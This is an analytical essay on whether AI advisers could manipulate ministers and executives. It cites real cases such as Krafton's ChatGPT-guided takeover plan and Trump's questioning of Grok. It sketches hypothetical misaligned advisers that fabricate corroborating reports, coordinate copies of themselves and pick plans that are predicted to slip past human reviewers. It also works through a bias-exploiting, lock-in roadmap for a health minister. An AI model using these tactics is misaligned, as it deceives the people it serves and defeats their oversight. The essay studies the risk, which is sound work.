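# Whether AI advice could manipulate people in power, and how far human judgement limits the risk

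## AI advice to people in power, and what counts as manipulation

A health minister wants shorter waiting lists for surgery. She gives an AI system her department's figures and asks for a plan. The system proposes ten steps, including pooling the lists of neighbouring hospitals, paying for evening operating sessions, moving scheduling data onto one platform and changing who signs contracts with private clinics. Each step looks reasonable. She removes one, softens another and sends the revised plan to her officials.

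Heads of government, ministers and chief executives now consult language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the example, the system is the adviser, and the minister, who has the power to act, is the decision-maker. She approved a roadmap, a plan of many steps that an adviser proposes and a decision-maker carries out. Could the steps together lead to an outcome she would reject if she foresaw it?

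One view is that AI advisers could manipulate people in power, because people make predictable errors and a capable enough misaligned adviser could design a plan to exploit those errors. A misaligned adviser is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The other view is that leaders and the officials who carry out their decisions would catch a bad plan or limit its effects, as long as people can still understand what the plan does.

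### Persuasion, manipulation and deference

All advice is meant to influence someone, so it matters where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, first defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the kind that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The persuader is open about their goals, the listener has room to reflect, and the persuasion fails if the evidence does not hold up under scrutiny.

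Manipulation is a form of persuasion that bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues, drawing on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum among others, describe two ways of doing this, which are exploiting a mental shortcut or bias and misrepresenting information. They also adopt the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that manipulation produces a "faulty mental state". A fear out of proportion to the danger would be one example. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion differs from manipulation because it forcibly narrows a person's choices. An adviser that threatened to publish a minister's private messages would be coercing her, even if her reasoning remained sound.

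Manipulation can also lead to a good outcome. Suppose an adviser uses one freak storm to frighten a minister into funding a flood barrier that the country needs anyway. Akbulut and colleagues would consider the process harmful, because the adviser did not respect her ability to deliberate, though possibly not the outcome. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. It prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The process matters to a decision-maker even when the result is good, because an adviser that can bypass her reasoning could also lead her to a bad decision.

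Deference means acting on advice because of who gave it, without judging its content. It isn't manipulation, and it is often sensible; most people defer to their surgeon. But rational persuasion depends on scrutiny, and a minister who defers has given that up, so a bad adviser can influence the minister's decisions without using any tricks.

The hard case is a briefing in which every sentence is true. Suppose five regions have tried pooled waiting lists, and waits fell in two and rose in three. A briefing that describes only the two successes will pass any check the minister makes of its contents, but it will leave her believing that pooling generally works. That is manipulation by misrepresentation, and it is also deception if the adviser left out the failures in order to create that belief. If the adviser instead says at the start that it will argue for pooling and that the case against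 is in the annex, the main text is just as one-sided, but the briefing is much closer to rational persuasion because the minister knows the adviser's goal and can easily find the missing evidence.

Wording can influence a decision in the same way as omission. "Nine in ten patients stay at their present hospital" and "one in ten must travel" report the same fact, and an adviser that picks whichever version will get the plan approved is relying on a known bias. Any one-page summary leaves things out, though, and nobody would call that manipulation if the missing detail could not have changed the decision. A rough test is whether the minister would still stand by the way she reached her decision if she learned what the adviser left out and why.

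The main danger may well be that an AI presents evidence selectively. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay from 2026, centres on a politician whose AI turns him against a longtime adviser. It suggests that AI persuasion would seldom need outright lies, only the highlighting of some evidence and the neglect of the rest. Its author admits to not having argued the point strongly. If this is right, checking an AI adviser's statements one by one offers less protection than it seems to, because it doesn't reveal what the AI left out.

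### Manipulation without intent

Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition of manipulation, which fits a swindler better than software. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, drops this requirement because a system may change its users' beliefs without its designers intending it, and because it is hard to say whether the system itself has any intent. Deception requires a purpose, but a plan can bypass a minister's reasoning without any person or system intending it, so the looser definition of manipulation is more useful for advice to leaders.

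The usual explanation of how this could happen starts with training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. When raters can't tell whether a hospital forecast is right, they will rate it on other things, such as a confident tone, agreement with their own views, or a lack of awkward caveats. Training then reinforces those traits. After enough rounds, the model may leave out the three failed regions simply because raters have liked similar answers. This can happen without the model having any aim concerning hospitals or the minister.

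*Artificial Influence* offers mostly indirect evidence for this. Its closest parallel is the recommender system, the software that chooses the next video or post. Critics have faulted YouTube's and Facebook's for leading users towards more extreme material because it held their attention. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated users of such a system and found that it could change how their preferences developed, though in 2023 it was unclear whether this happened to real people. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, is explicitly designed to optimise the number of turns in a conversation. It averaged 23 turns a session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although nobody at Google had wanted the model to have that effect.

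In the same paper, however, training on human ratings raised GPT-4's score on one test of truthful answering, TruthfulQA, from about 29% to 59%. Training an AI to win approval can therefore also make it more truthful, presumably where the people giving the ratings know or can look up the answer. This is much less likely with a ten-step plan for a health service, because its results will take years to appear.

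### An AI that only answers questions

Researchers once looked to advice as the safe form of AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. The idea was attractive because an oracle moves no money and gives no orders, and a person has to read its answer and decide what to do.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related proposal in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but in his view it has no goal of its own to maximise. It shows a route that the driver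 is free to ignore.

*Tools versus agents*, another forum post, quotes Karnofsky's step-by-step account of the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it in a readable form, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well. In the post's example, an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would show both to a person, who would reject the first.

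The minister's ten steps are tool output in this sense, so they face the first objection to the proposal, which is that advice affects the world through the people who act on it. Even perfect isolation of the machine doesn't help, because its answers have to get out for it to be useful. A skilled enough oracle might talk its keepers into giving it more control, for example through feigned goodwill, bribery or blackmail. It might also give answers whose side effects led to the same result without anyone noticing. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that even a design this narrow presents considerable challenges.

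The reply to Karnofsky from the institute's side focused on the seemingly harmless step in which the tool displays its plan. A chess computer's complete explanation for recommending a pawn move would be a search tree of billions of possible continuations, which no one can read. Any explanation the user gets is therefore a selection made by the system.

Developers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand and scoring the system on the outcomes. The system produces a text t, the reader responds with an action h(t), and the score is P(h(t)). But a system that maximises this score chooses words for their effect on the reader, and the truth of t matters only to the extent that it changes h(t). The reply borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is near and unavoidable because it predicts that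 the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

Scoring the system on the accuracy of the reader's beliefs would remove some of these failures. But someone would then have to define accurate beliefs about a plan's relevant consequences precisely enough for a program to use. That requires deciding which consequences are relevant, which is the same problem the selective briefing raised.

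None of this makes human approval worthless, and the reply did not claim that it does. The reply left open how much safety approval adds, and acknowledged that its side of the debate had made little progress in stating the issue precisely. The argument also assumes a system that searches possible texts for the one with the best effect. Language models don't run that explicit search, but training them on ratings pushes in the same direction, because a rating is a reader's reaction to a text.

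### Documented use by leaders

Much of the use on public record is routine. Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, said in August 2025 that he quite often consulted AI tools for a second opinion. Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes the kind of question he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" In Britain, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for policy advice while he was technology secretary, and also which podcasts he should appear on. Practice varies even within one ministry. According to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), Kyle's successor and the country's AI minister had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointment in September 2025. It is not publicly known whether the answers changed any of Kristersson's or Kyle's decisions.

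In October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's Gemini to defend his decision to bring the heads of two investigative bodies into Cabinet meetings, which critics said endangered the bodies' independence. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), the answer was that the law places both bodies under the president's authority, and that the demand to keep their chiefs out contradicts the law. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got warnings about damage to perceived independence. The two sets of answers are compatible, because a president can have legal authority over a body and still damage public confidence in its independence. One opponent, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump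 isn't telling* (2026). If she was right, Lee himself determined which answer he got.

Lee's office said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. The dates fit that account, because he had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January. His private use is harder to assess. Before he took office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

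The evidence is thinnest for the case with the highest stakes. TIME reported in October 2026 that President Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, during a private meeting with Musk at the White House (passage reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, Goddard, 2026). Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to one official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026.

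Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, a Romanian account drawn from news agencies, points out that nothing in TIME's report indicates that Grok recommended the capture. It is unknown whether Trump had already made up his mind or whether Grok's answer mentioned any risks. When reporters asked him in September 2026 how he uses AI, he declined to say. Grok's effect on Trump was clearer after the operation. Crowds did celebrate, as Grok had forecast, and officials said that Trump came away thinking Grok ingenious. One good forecast had improved its track record, meaning how its past advice has turned out in the eyes of the decision-maker. Antena 3 also reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the department used Grok in the war against Iran to support deploying forces and selecting targets.

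A Delaware court case gives the fullest view of a leader following a chatbot's plan. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio behind the game *Subnautica* for $500 million and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in charge of it in the meantime. By mid-2025, Krafton's own projections put the extra payment at about $192 million in the base case. Its chief executive thought that paying would make him look like a pushover. After his legal team warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the payment and would expose the company to legal risk, he turned to ChatGPT for help.

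*How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, describes what followed. The chatbot first told Krafton's chief executive that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". Then, at its suggestion, he formed a task force to renegotiate the deal or take over the studio. The chatbot also supplied a detailed strategy, which included talking points for the negotiations, instructions to lock the studio out of its publishing platform, materials for a legal defence, and a mix of financial pressure and softer inducements to stay. Krafton followed most of it and dismissed the three leaders on 1 July 2025. In March 2026 the court ruled that the company had broken the contract, put the studio's chief executive back in charge and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days. The judge wrote that Krafton's chief executive had consulted the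 chatbot "to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

This was a real plan, and a powerful man carried out most of it after his own lawyers had warned him against the dismissals at its centre. The case is still weak evidence of manipulation, because he wanted to escape the payment before he opened ChatGPT, and the plan served that aim, though badly. It is difficult to establish now whether the chatbot's answers hardened his resolve or only gave him a method, because he admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant logs.

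## The case that an advanced AI adviser could steer a leader

Krafton's chief executive already wanted to escape the payment when he asked a chatbot for help, but some writers on AI risk argue that an AI adviser could lead someone in power to a decision he had no wish to make. The fullest statement of this argument is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the essay about the politician who turns on a longtime adviser. Its author wrote it in early 2026, after running tabletop exercises devised by the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very fast AI progress. Players in these exercises have to decide how persuasive AI systems would be once they outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold, and the author thinks most players guess too low. The argument is therefore about systems far more capable than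 any that Kristersson, Lee or Trump consulted.

### The politician and his aide

In the story, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime aide is secretly undermining him. It makes the accusation openly, in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month the accusation seems to gather support. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work lately and leaves much of the job to his own AI. A think tank report has graphs showing that the aide's foreign policy suggestions have been consistently misguided, and the politician doesn't know that an AI fabricated the report. Constituents, some real and some fake, flood him with emails about the issue the aide had told him to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for the case against its claim, it gives him the weakest counterarguments available.

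The leader has good reason to listen to the AI. He once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill. His state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, his approval rating fell sharply, and the AI spent hours helping him recover. So when he has to decide about the aide, he may hesitate, remember times when the AI was wrong, and still go with the adviser that has proved most capable. The author suspects that most cases would be less dramatic. The accusation would look like the other surprising things the AI had told him that turned out to be true, and he would never think to check it.

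The author expects such an AI to get most people to do something "slightly crazy", like dropping a trusted aide on false evidence, but not to believe that 1+1=3. The author doubts that it would need to go that far, because several odd decisions could together do great damage even if none was a catastrophe alone. Dropping the aide could add to the damage, for example, because he might have objected to the next odd decision.

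### Why he would believe it

The AI in the story earns most of its influence honestly. The politician has done well by listening to it, so he has got into the habit of believing what it tells him, and he believes the lie too. Trusting the AI is usually sensible for him, and the author thinks people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay by Beth Barnes, describes how an "assistant bot" could gain influence over its users. The bot first gives correct answers about daily life, which users can check for themselves. They then consult it on questions where they can't judge the answers, expecting it to be more reliable than their friends, and let it choose and summarise their news. Barnes put the chance at 30% that AI would have this effect on about half of its users at least a year before it could plan strategy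 over long periods, but she called her figures "very made-up".

An AI adviser's good record on questions a leader can check is weaker evidence than it seems that its other advice is reliable. A politician soon learns whether the AI's forecast about a bill was right, but he may never learn whether an aide it called disloyal really was. An AI with a hidden aim would have good reason to be accurate about bills, because that accuracy would make a lie about the aide more believable.

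Most of what the politician reads also passes through the AI. It can rank his messages, leave out an article that contradicts it, or summarise the article uncharitably. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and that leading models would soon be on every network in the department, including classified ones. Human advisers have always filtered what leaders see. But in a reply to a critic, the essay's author argues that such advisers found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and that leaders still did most of the thinking about whether a claim was true. An AI that served as both executive assistant and chief adviser would take over some of that thinking.

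An AI in that position can use selective evidence more effectively because it knows which kinds of evidence have convinced the politician before. It can present a request as good for his constituents and his re-election, and it can usually fit the new claim into what he already believes, so he doesn't have to change his mind about anything important to him.

By the time the politician decides, half a dozen sources agree that the aide is disloyal, but all of them trace back to the same AI. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the aide is disloyal, and that each source is twice as likely to accuse the aide if the charge is true as if it is false. Six independent sources would double the odds six times, multiplying them by 64 and raising the chance to about 77%. Six sources that repeat a single one would double the odds only once, raising the chance to just under 10%. If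 he doesn't know that the sources share an origin, he can reason correctly and still be far too confident that the aide is disloyal.

To do this deliberately, the copies of the AI that serve the chief of staff, the think tank and the politician would have to work toward the same goal. According to the essay, this is harder without a shared memory, though the copies could coordinate through shared documents. The essay recommends that governments avoid large shared memory banks. False corroboration can also happen by accident, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Invented evidence has already reached officials without any plot. A reader of the essay pointed to the police in the English West Midlands, who supported a ban on Israeli football fans by citing a previous visit by their team that an AI had made up.

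The last part of the mechanism is rivalry. A politician who checks everything moves more slowly than an opponent who doesn't and, according to the essay, will probably lose. I'd trust this step least if it were meant to cover all of government.

 

The value of speed depends on the decision. A trading firm may lose money by waiting an hour, while a health minister with a two-year waiting list has time for a week's review. Krafton acted quickly on its chatbot's plan and lost in court.

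Somebody might still tell the politician the truth, though the author doubts that it would help much. The aide could protest in person, but his would be one argument against many. The author cites as a precedent tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. The parallel is loose, since the executives profited from what they said, while the politician gains nothing from losing a loyal aide.

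A rival AI could expose the lie if it were inclined to and someone had put it in a position to. The politician might then distrust both systems, side with one of them, or assume the lie was the sort of mistake AI systems make. The author still thinks a government could design a procedure for getting useful answers from AI systems that disagree, and recommends using rival systems to catch each other's lies.

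### Errors that a system can learn

The story of the aide depends mostly on trust and control of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky made another argument, about human judgement, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised. He starts from the claim that the people who rate an AI's answers make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which a system that learns from their ratings will learn too.

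The rating of a plan can be written as R = V + E + N, where V is how good the plan really is, E is the raters' consistent error and N is chance. Over many ratings N averages out but E doesn't, so a system trained on them learns to predict V + E. The plan with the highest predicted rating will tend to have both a high V and a high E, which means it is probably worse than it looks. E is small where raters can check the facts, as on TruthfulQA, but could be large for a ten-year health plan.

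Yudkowsky draws a much harsher conclusion, that an AI which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. The formula alone predicts only plans that please too much. His conclusion also requires assumptions about how capable the system is and what it is free to do.

He also argues that people couldn't spot the trick by reading the plan. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because it relies on laws of physics they don't know. MIRI applies the same reasoning to the human mind, which people understand poorly. If so, a minister might read every word of a briefing and not see why it convinced her.

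An AI adviser could manipulate a leader without being hostile. Image-recognition software can label thousands of photographs correctly and then fail on one that has been altered too slightly for a person to notice, which researchers call an adversarial example. Human judgement may have similar gaps, and an AI that sincerely looked for the argument a minister would find most convincing could end up searching for them. Unlike the software, the minister can notice that something feels wrong. That defence works against many salesmen, but it is less useful when instinct and careful reasoning err in the same direction, as they often do when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true.

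Manipulation may also be easier to train than protection against it. A developer only has to check whether the person agreed to know whether an attempt worked. A system that guards against manipulation has to distinguish it from useful information, and the selective briefing on pooled waiting lists shows how hard that can be. Companies already have commercial reasons to work on the easier task, and El-Sayed and Brown (2024) note that a growing number of AI applications explicitly aim to produce persuasive content. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who earn $20 an hour to talk to a system and then report their opinions.

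She also saw difficulties. What people say straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will do a month later. Evolution has probably made people hard for strangers to manipulate, since those who were easy to fool would have done badly. Attempts to change political views in short encounters have had small effects. *Risks from AI persuasion* therefore puts more weight on long relationships with a trusted system. Leaders are also too few for a developer to run 30 million trials on them, so it would have to train on ordinary people and hope that the results carried over.

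### How a roadmap could use these errors

The health minister's plan to shorten waiting lists can show how this might work. Suppose the adviser's real aim is to make hospitals unable to schedule surgery without it. The minister would refuse if asked outright, so the adviser does not state this aim in the plan. All the figures that follow are invented.

The plan opens with the price of a conventional solution, £2 billion for new surgical centres. This is anchoring, in which people's later judgements shift towards the first number they see. Next to £2 billion, £150 million for a shared scheduling platform looks modest, and the minister doesn't ask why a similar platform elsewhere cost £60 million. The covering note also flatters her by describing the plan as a development of a speech she gave in the spring. This is partly true, since the speech did mention pooling lists, and she is less likely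 to look for faults in a plan she thinks was her own idea.

Average waits are forecast to fall from 40 weeks to 25 within eighteen months. People tend to be overconfident about their projects and to expect them to finish sooner than similar projects did. The minister and her officials share that tendency, so the date doesn't seem odd to them. They set aside no money to keep the old booking system running in case of delay.

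The plan then proceeds in small steps. In the first month, two hospitals try the platform, and she can cancel at any time. By the fourth month, a whole region has joined. In the eighth, the platform starts ranking patients by urgency, though surgeons are free to overrule it. In the twelfth, surgeons who overrule it have to start giving written reasons. Each request goes only a little further than the one before, and to refuse it she would have to go back on something she has already defended in public.

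By the fourteenth month the department has spent £110 million and waits have fallen by only two weeks. That money is gone either way, so whether to continue should depend on what the remaining £40 million would buy and what else it could pay for. But people find it hard to abandon something they have paid for (the sunk cost fallacy), and the adviser puts the £110 million in the first line of its update. She continues with the project. A few months later the licence for the old booking system expires, and regional boards begin signing contracts with private clinics based on the platform's rankings.

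By then the plan can work without any further error, because even a perfectly rational minister might keep the platform if going back would take a year and cost £200 million. The main mistake came in the fourth month, when nobody asked what it would take to leave. An official who asked this at every stage could have spoiled the plan without discovering the adviser's aim or spotting any false statements.

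Software suppliers and consultants have led governments into arrangements like this without AI. An advanced adviser might add patience and detailed knowledge of which errors this particular minister makes. Psychologists have documented each of these tendencies in ordinary people, but that doesn't show they would combine so neatly against a minister with a staff, a finance ministry and an opposition watching her.

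### The arithmetic of selection

A minister's staff could be very good at reviewing plans and still let a harmful one through. Suppose an AI adviser can draw up 200 harmful plans, and the minister's reviewer wrongly passes 5% of such plans, or about 10 of the 200. If the adviser submitted one at random, it would succeed one time in twenty. If it could predict which ten the reviewer would pass, it could submit only those and succeed every time. The reviewer would be just as careful as before, but her 95% success rate applies to harmful plans in general, not to plans selected because she would pass them.

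The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If the adviser is right about 90% of the plans she would pass and 90% of those she would reject, it picks out 9 of the 10 that would pass and 19 of the 190 that wouldn't. A plan chosen at random from these 28 has about a 32% chance of passing. With 99% accuracy, the chance rises to about 84%.

This argument depends on the reviewer's errors being predictable, as Yudkowsky supposes. If she misses a plan because she slept badly, the adviser couldn't have predicted that from the plan. But only some of her errors need to be predictable. Suppose she misses 4 of the 200 plans because she never reads the clauses on data hosting. The adviser needs only one of those. A second reviewer helps a great deal if her errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Together they would pass 5% of 5% of the plans, or an average of half a plan in 200. If both trained in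 the same place, or both use the same AI to check their work, the number could stay close to ten.

A reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful step when a plan contains many of them. If a plan contains ten and the minister reviewing it catches each with probability 98%, independently, she has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of catching them all and an 18% chance of missing at least one. But she would nearly always catch at least nine, which should make her suspicious of the adviser, though it might not if each step looked like an honest mistake.

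The 18% also applies only if a single step can do harm on its own. If the harm required all ten steps, the chance of a reviewer missing every one would be 0.02 to the tenth power, which is practically zero. This calculation doesn't apply to the waiting-list plan because none of its steps is harmful on its own. A reviewer who checks them one at a time could correctly approve every step and still miss the danger of the steps combined.

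An AI that advises many people can choose which people to back as well as which plans. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online essay, describes a hypothetical AI that backs many human allies and concentrates on those who make progress. It argues that the heads of AI companies are the obvious first targets because they already expect AI to turn out well, are fond of what they helped to create, and control software that reaches close to a billion people. The essay offers no evidence that they are easier to persuade than anyone else. But if even one official in twenty were susceptible, an AI that advised 200 officials would have about ten it could influence.

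### What the case assumes

The adviser in these examples has an aim of its own. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* explicitly assumes this, and suggests that a foreign state might have tampered with the training data to create a secret loyalty, or that powerful misaligned systems might seek power in general. It also assumes that developers find it hard to train the behaviour away, that different AI systems collude, and that nobody has put protections in place. These conditions are deliberately pessimistic. Experiments are needed to find out whether any real system has such an aim.

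Part of the argument applies even to an AI without an aim. If it drafts 200 plans and shows the minister the one she is most likely to approve, it is still selecting for her errors, so the plans she sees will look better than they are. But those plans would go wrong in various directions, and only an AI with an aim would make them go wrong in the same direction month after month, as in the waiting-list example.

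The adviser must also be able to predict the reviewer. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposed that an AI could simulate a person in detail, test arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. Another objected that the most persuasive people in history relied on much more than words. Charles Manson, who led a murderous cult in California, used drugs and power games on his followers. An adviser confined to written briefings has fewer means of influence than Manson had, but it sees how the minister responds. When she removed one step from its plan and softened another, she revealed something about what she notices. A few dozen edits like that may not be enough to predict her next decision, especially on a subject she has never dealt with.

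## The case that human judgement would hold until people can no longer follow

A minister can study an AI adviser while it learns from her edits. She sees which of its forecasts came true, which of its proposals her officials found absurd, and who would benefit from its plans. Sceptics about AI manipulation think people are good at this kind of checking, and expect it to work even against a very capable system as long as people can still understand its proposals.

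### Open vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has described in detail how people check what others tell them. His account begins with an evolutionary argument that Richard Dawkins and a colleague set out in the 1970s and 1980s. If listeners had usually lost by believing what they heard, those who ignored it would have left more descendants, and eventually nobody would have listened. People do listen, so they must have some way of separating useful messages from harmful ones.

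Mercier's 2017 review *How Gullible Are We?* finds that experiments support this. People compare a message with what they already believe, judge the arguments that come with it, and put more trust in a source that seems competent and well-meaning. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier calls this open vigilance. It is "open" because the same checks let people accept a surprising claim when the source is reliable or the argument is good.

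A minister can question an AI's advice without being better at planning than the AI. Suppose the AI tells the health minister that evening operating sessions will cut waits by a third. She knows her hospitals are short of anaesthetists, so the figure seems high, and she remembers the AI was too optimistic about staffing last year. She asks for its reasoning and shows it to a surgeon, who points out that the same anaesthetists would have to work both shifts.

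People also become harder to convince as the consequences of being wrong get worse. They may hold odd beliefs casually when nothing depends on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring. One believer went there with a rifle, but Mercier observes that most people who said they believed the rumour did nothing, or at most left a bad review, which isn't how people behave when they think children nearby are in danger.

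The example of the politician whose AI accuses his aide shows how trust and stakes interact. Let p be the chance he gave beforehand that the aide was disloyal, and t the chance that the AI is honest. Assume that an honest AI would accuse the aide only if the charge were true, while a dishonest one would accuse him either way. After the accusation, the chance that the aide is disloyal is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − t)). If p is 5% and t is 80%, that chance is about 21%. If dismissing a loyal aide would be nine times as bad as keeping a disloyal one, the politician should dismiss him only if the chance of disloyalty is above 90%, so he should keep him. He should still keep him if t is 99%, which raises the chance to 84%. If t is 99.9%, the chance is 98%, and he should dismiss him.

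Mercier's account suggests that people judge goodwill as well as competence. This is a reply to believers in the danger, who would say that a long run of good advice could raise a politician's trust in an AI to 99.9%. Being right about a hundred bills shows that the AI is competent, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI means well. A politician who judges the two separately has no reason to trust it that much.

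Mercier concludes from people's vigilance that deception is rare and usually fails. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests, but finds this conclusion far less convincing. The objection is fair because liars choose when to lie and to whom, so someone who catches most lies may still fall for the ones a liar thinks worth telling.

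Vigilance might also work less well on machines. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also let them bypass vigilance, even when they are accurate and not trying to deceive. For example, a clear and patient answer from a person is some evidence of knowledge, since most people struggle to talk clearly for an hour about a subject they don't understand. But a language model is fluent on nearly every subject, including those it gets wrong. People also consider what a speaker stands to gain, and a chatbot doesn't appear to gain anything.

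Sceptics answer that people would adapt. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford objects that the pessimists imagine trust in models staying high while the models become less reliable. He expects invented facts to reduce that trust. The football case in the West Midlands partly supports him, since the local police chief resigned after the invented match was discovered. But the police had already used the false evidence by then, and the correction depended on the claim being easy for outsiders to check, unlike the charge against the aide.

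### What election campaigns achieve

Sceptics also point to how little professional persuaders accomplish. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns. In such experiments, campaigns contact randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters who were not contacted. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

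Mercier takes a similar view of mass persuasion. As the host of his 80,000 Hours interview summarised it, religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion much, and people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

However, it is unusually hard to change minds in a general election. Most voters already prefer a party, hear from both sides, and have no particular reason to trust a canvasser. By contrast, a minister may have no opinion about scheduling platforms until her AI adviser brings them up, and she has asked for its advice. Kalla and Broockman found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where people can't use party labels to decide how to vote.

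They also found two exceptions within general elections. Campaigns had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. Campaigns also had some effect, though it faded, when they contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately. An AI adviser would often be in a better position than these campaigns, because it can reach the minister before she has formed a view, knows a good deal about what persuades her, and can return to the subject every morning before the effect fades. The campaign results are good evidence against the idea that clever messages can persuade anyone of anything, but much weaker evidence about how far a trusted adviser could persuade a minister.

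### Whether machines will learn persuasion late

Some sceptics doubt that AI will become much better than people at persuasion any time soon. They argue that our ancestors did better if they could win allies and partners, so evolution has been improving human persuasion for a very long time, but it did nothing comparable for advanced mathematics. AI should therefore overtake people in mathematics and programming well before it does in persuasion. The mathematical part of this prediction has held up well, since AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, but we can't infer from this how long persuasion will take to follow.

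People who make this argument sometimes concede that language models can already write good arguments for the US Supreme Court and convincing posts on a forum where users invite others to change their minds. They add that these settings reward research and orderly reasoning, which are different from what a cult leader does. This is true, but a ministerial briefing is much more like a court argument than a cult leader's persuasion, because it is written, full of evidence, and addressed to someone who expects it to affect her decision.

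A related argument is that there is a fairly low limit to how far people can be persuaded, because they are unpredictable and resist when they sense that someone is trying to influence them. This seems more plausible for a single message to millions than for a long relationship with one person, where the adviser can see which arguments fail and try others.

Training data could also be an obstacle. A model that learns from text may become good at predicting what people believe or want without getting any practice at changing it. At her rate of $20 an hour, Barnes's $100 million would buy 30 million short conversations. A longer relationship, of ten minutes a day for 250 working days, would take almost 42 hours and cost about $830 a person. The same budget would pay for only 120,000 of these, and the developer would have to wait a year for the results. Practising on other AI systems would be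 cheaper, but what the model learned might not work on people.

People who believe in the risk reply that AI companies already have an enormous number of real conversations. In some of them, a user starts with one view, asks for the other side and then says the chatbot has changed their mind. A company could compare models by how often this happens and how long it takes. But these records rarely show what people did a month later, which is what matters for a roadmap. The more serious reply is that an AI might not need much practice. If it knows far more than the minister about hospitals, it can persuade her with information alone, even if it is socially clumsy.

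Developers can also restrict what their models say. In a comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one sceptic expected developers not to let AI systems "say what they want" on the very biggest issues, such as whether AI systems are misaligned or conscious. Cody Rushing, who wrote the essay, agreed that developers would try, but had no strong view on whether they would succeed well enough, especially if training models to behave as intended proves very hard. These restrictions would also miss the waiting-list plan, which mentions none of those issues. A developer can write a rule about claims of AI consciousness far more easily than one about leaving a £60 million comparison out of a hospital briefing.

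### When leaders can no longer follow

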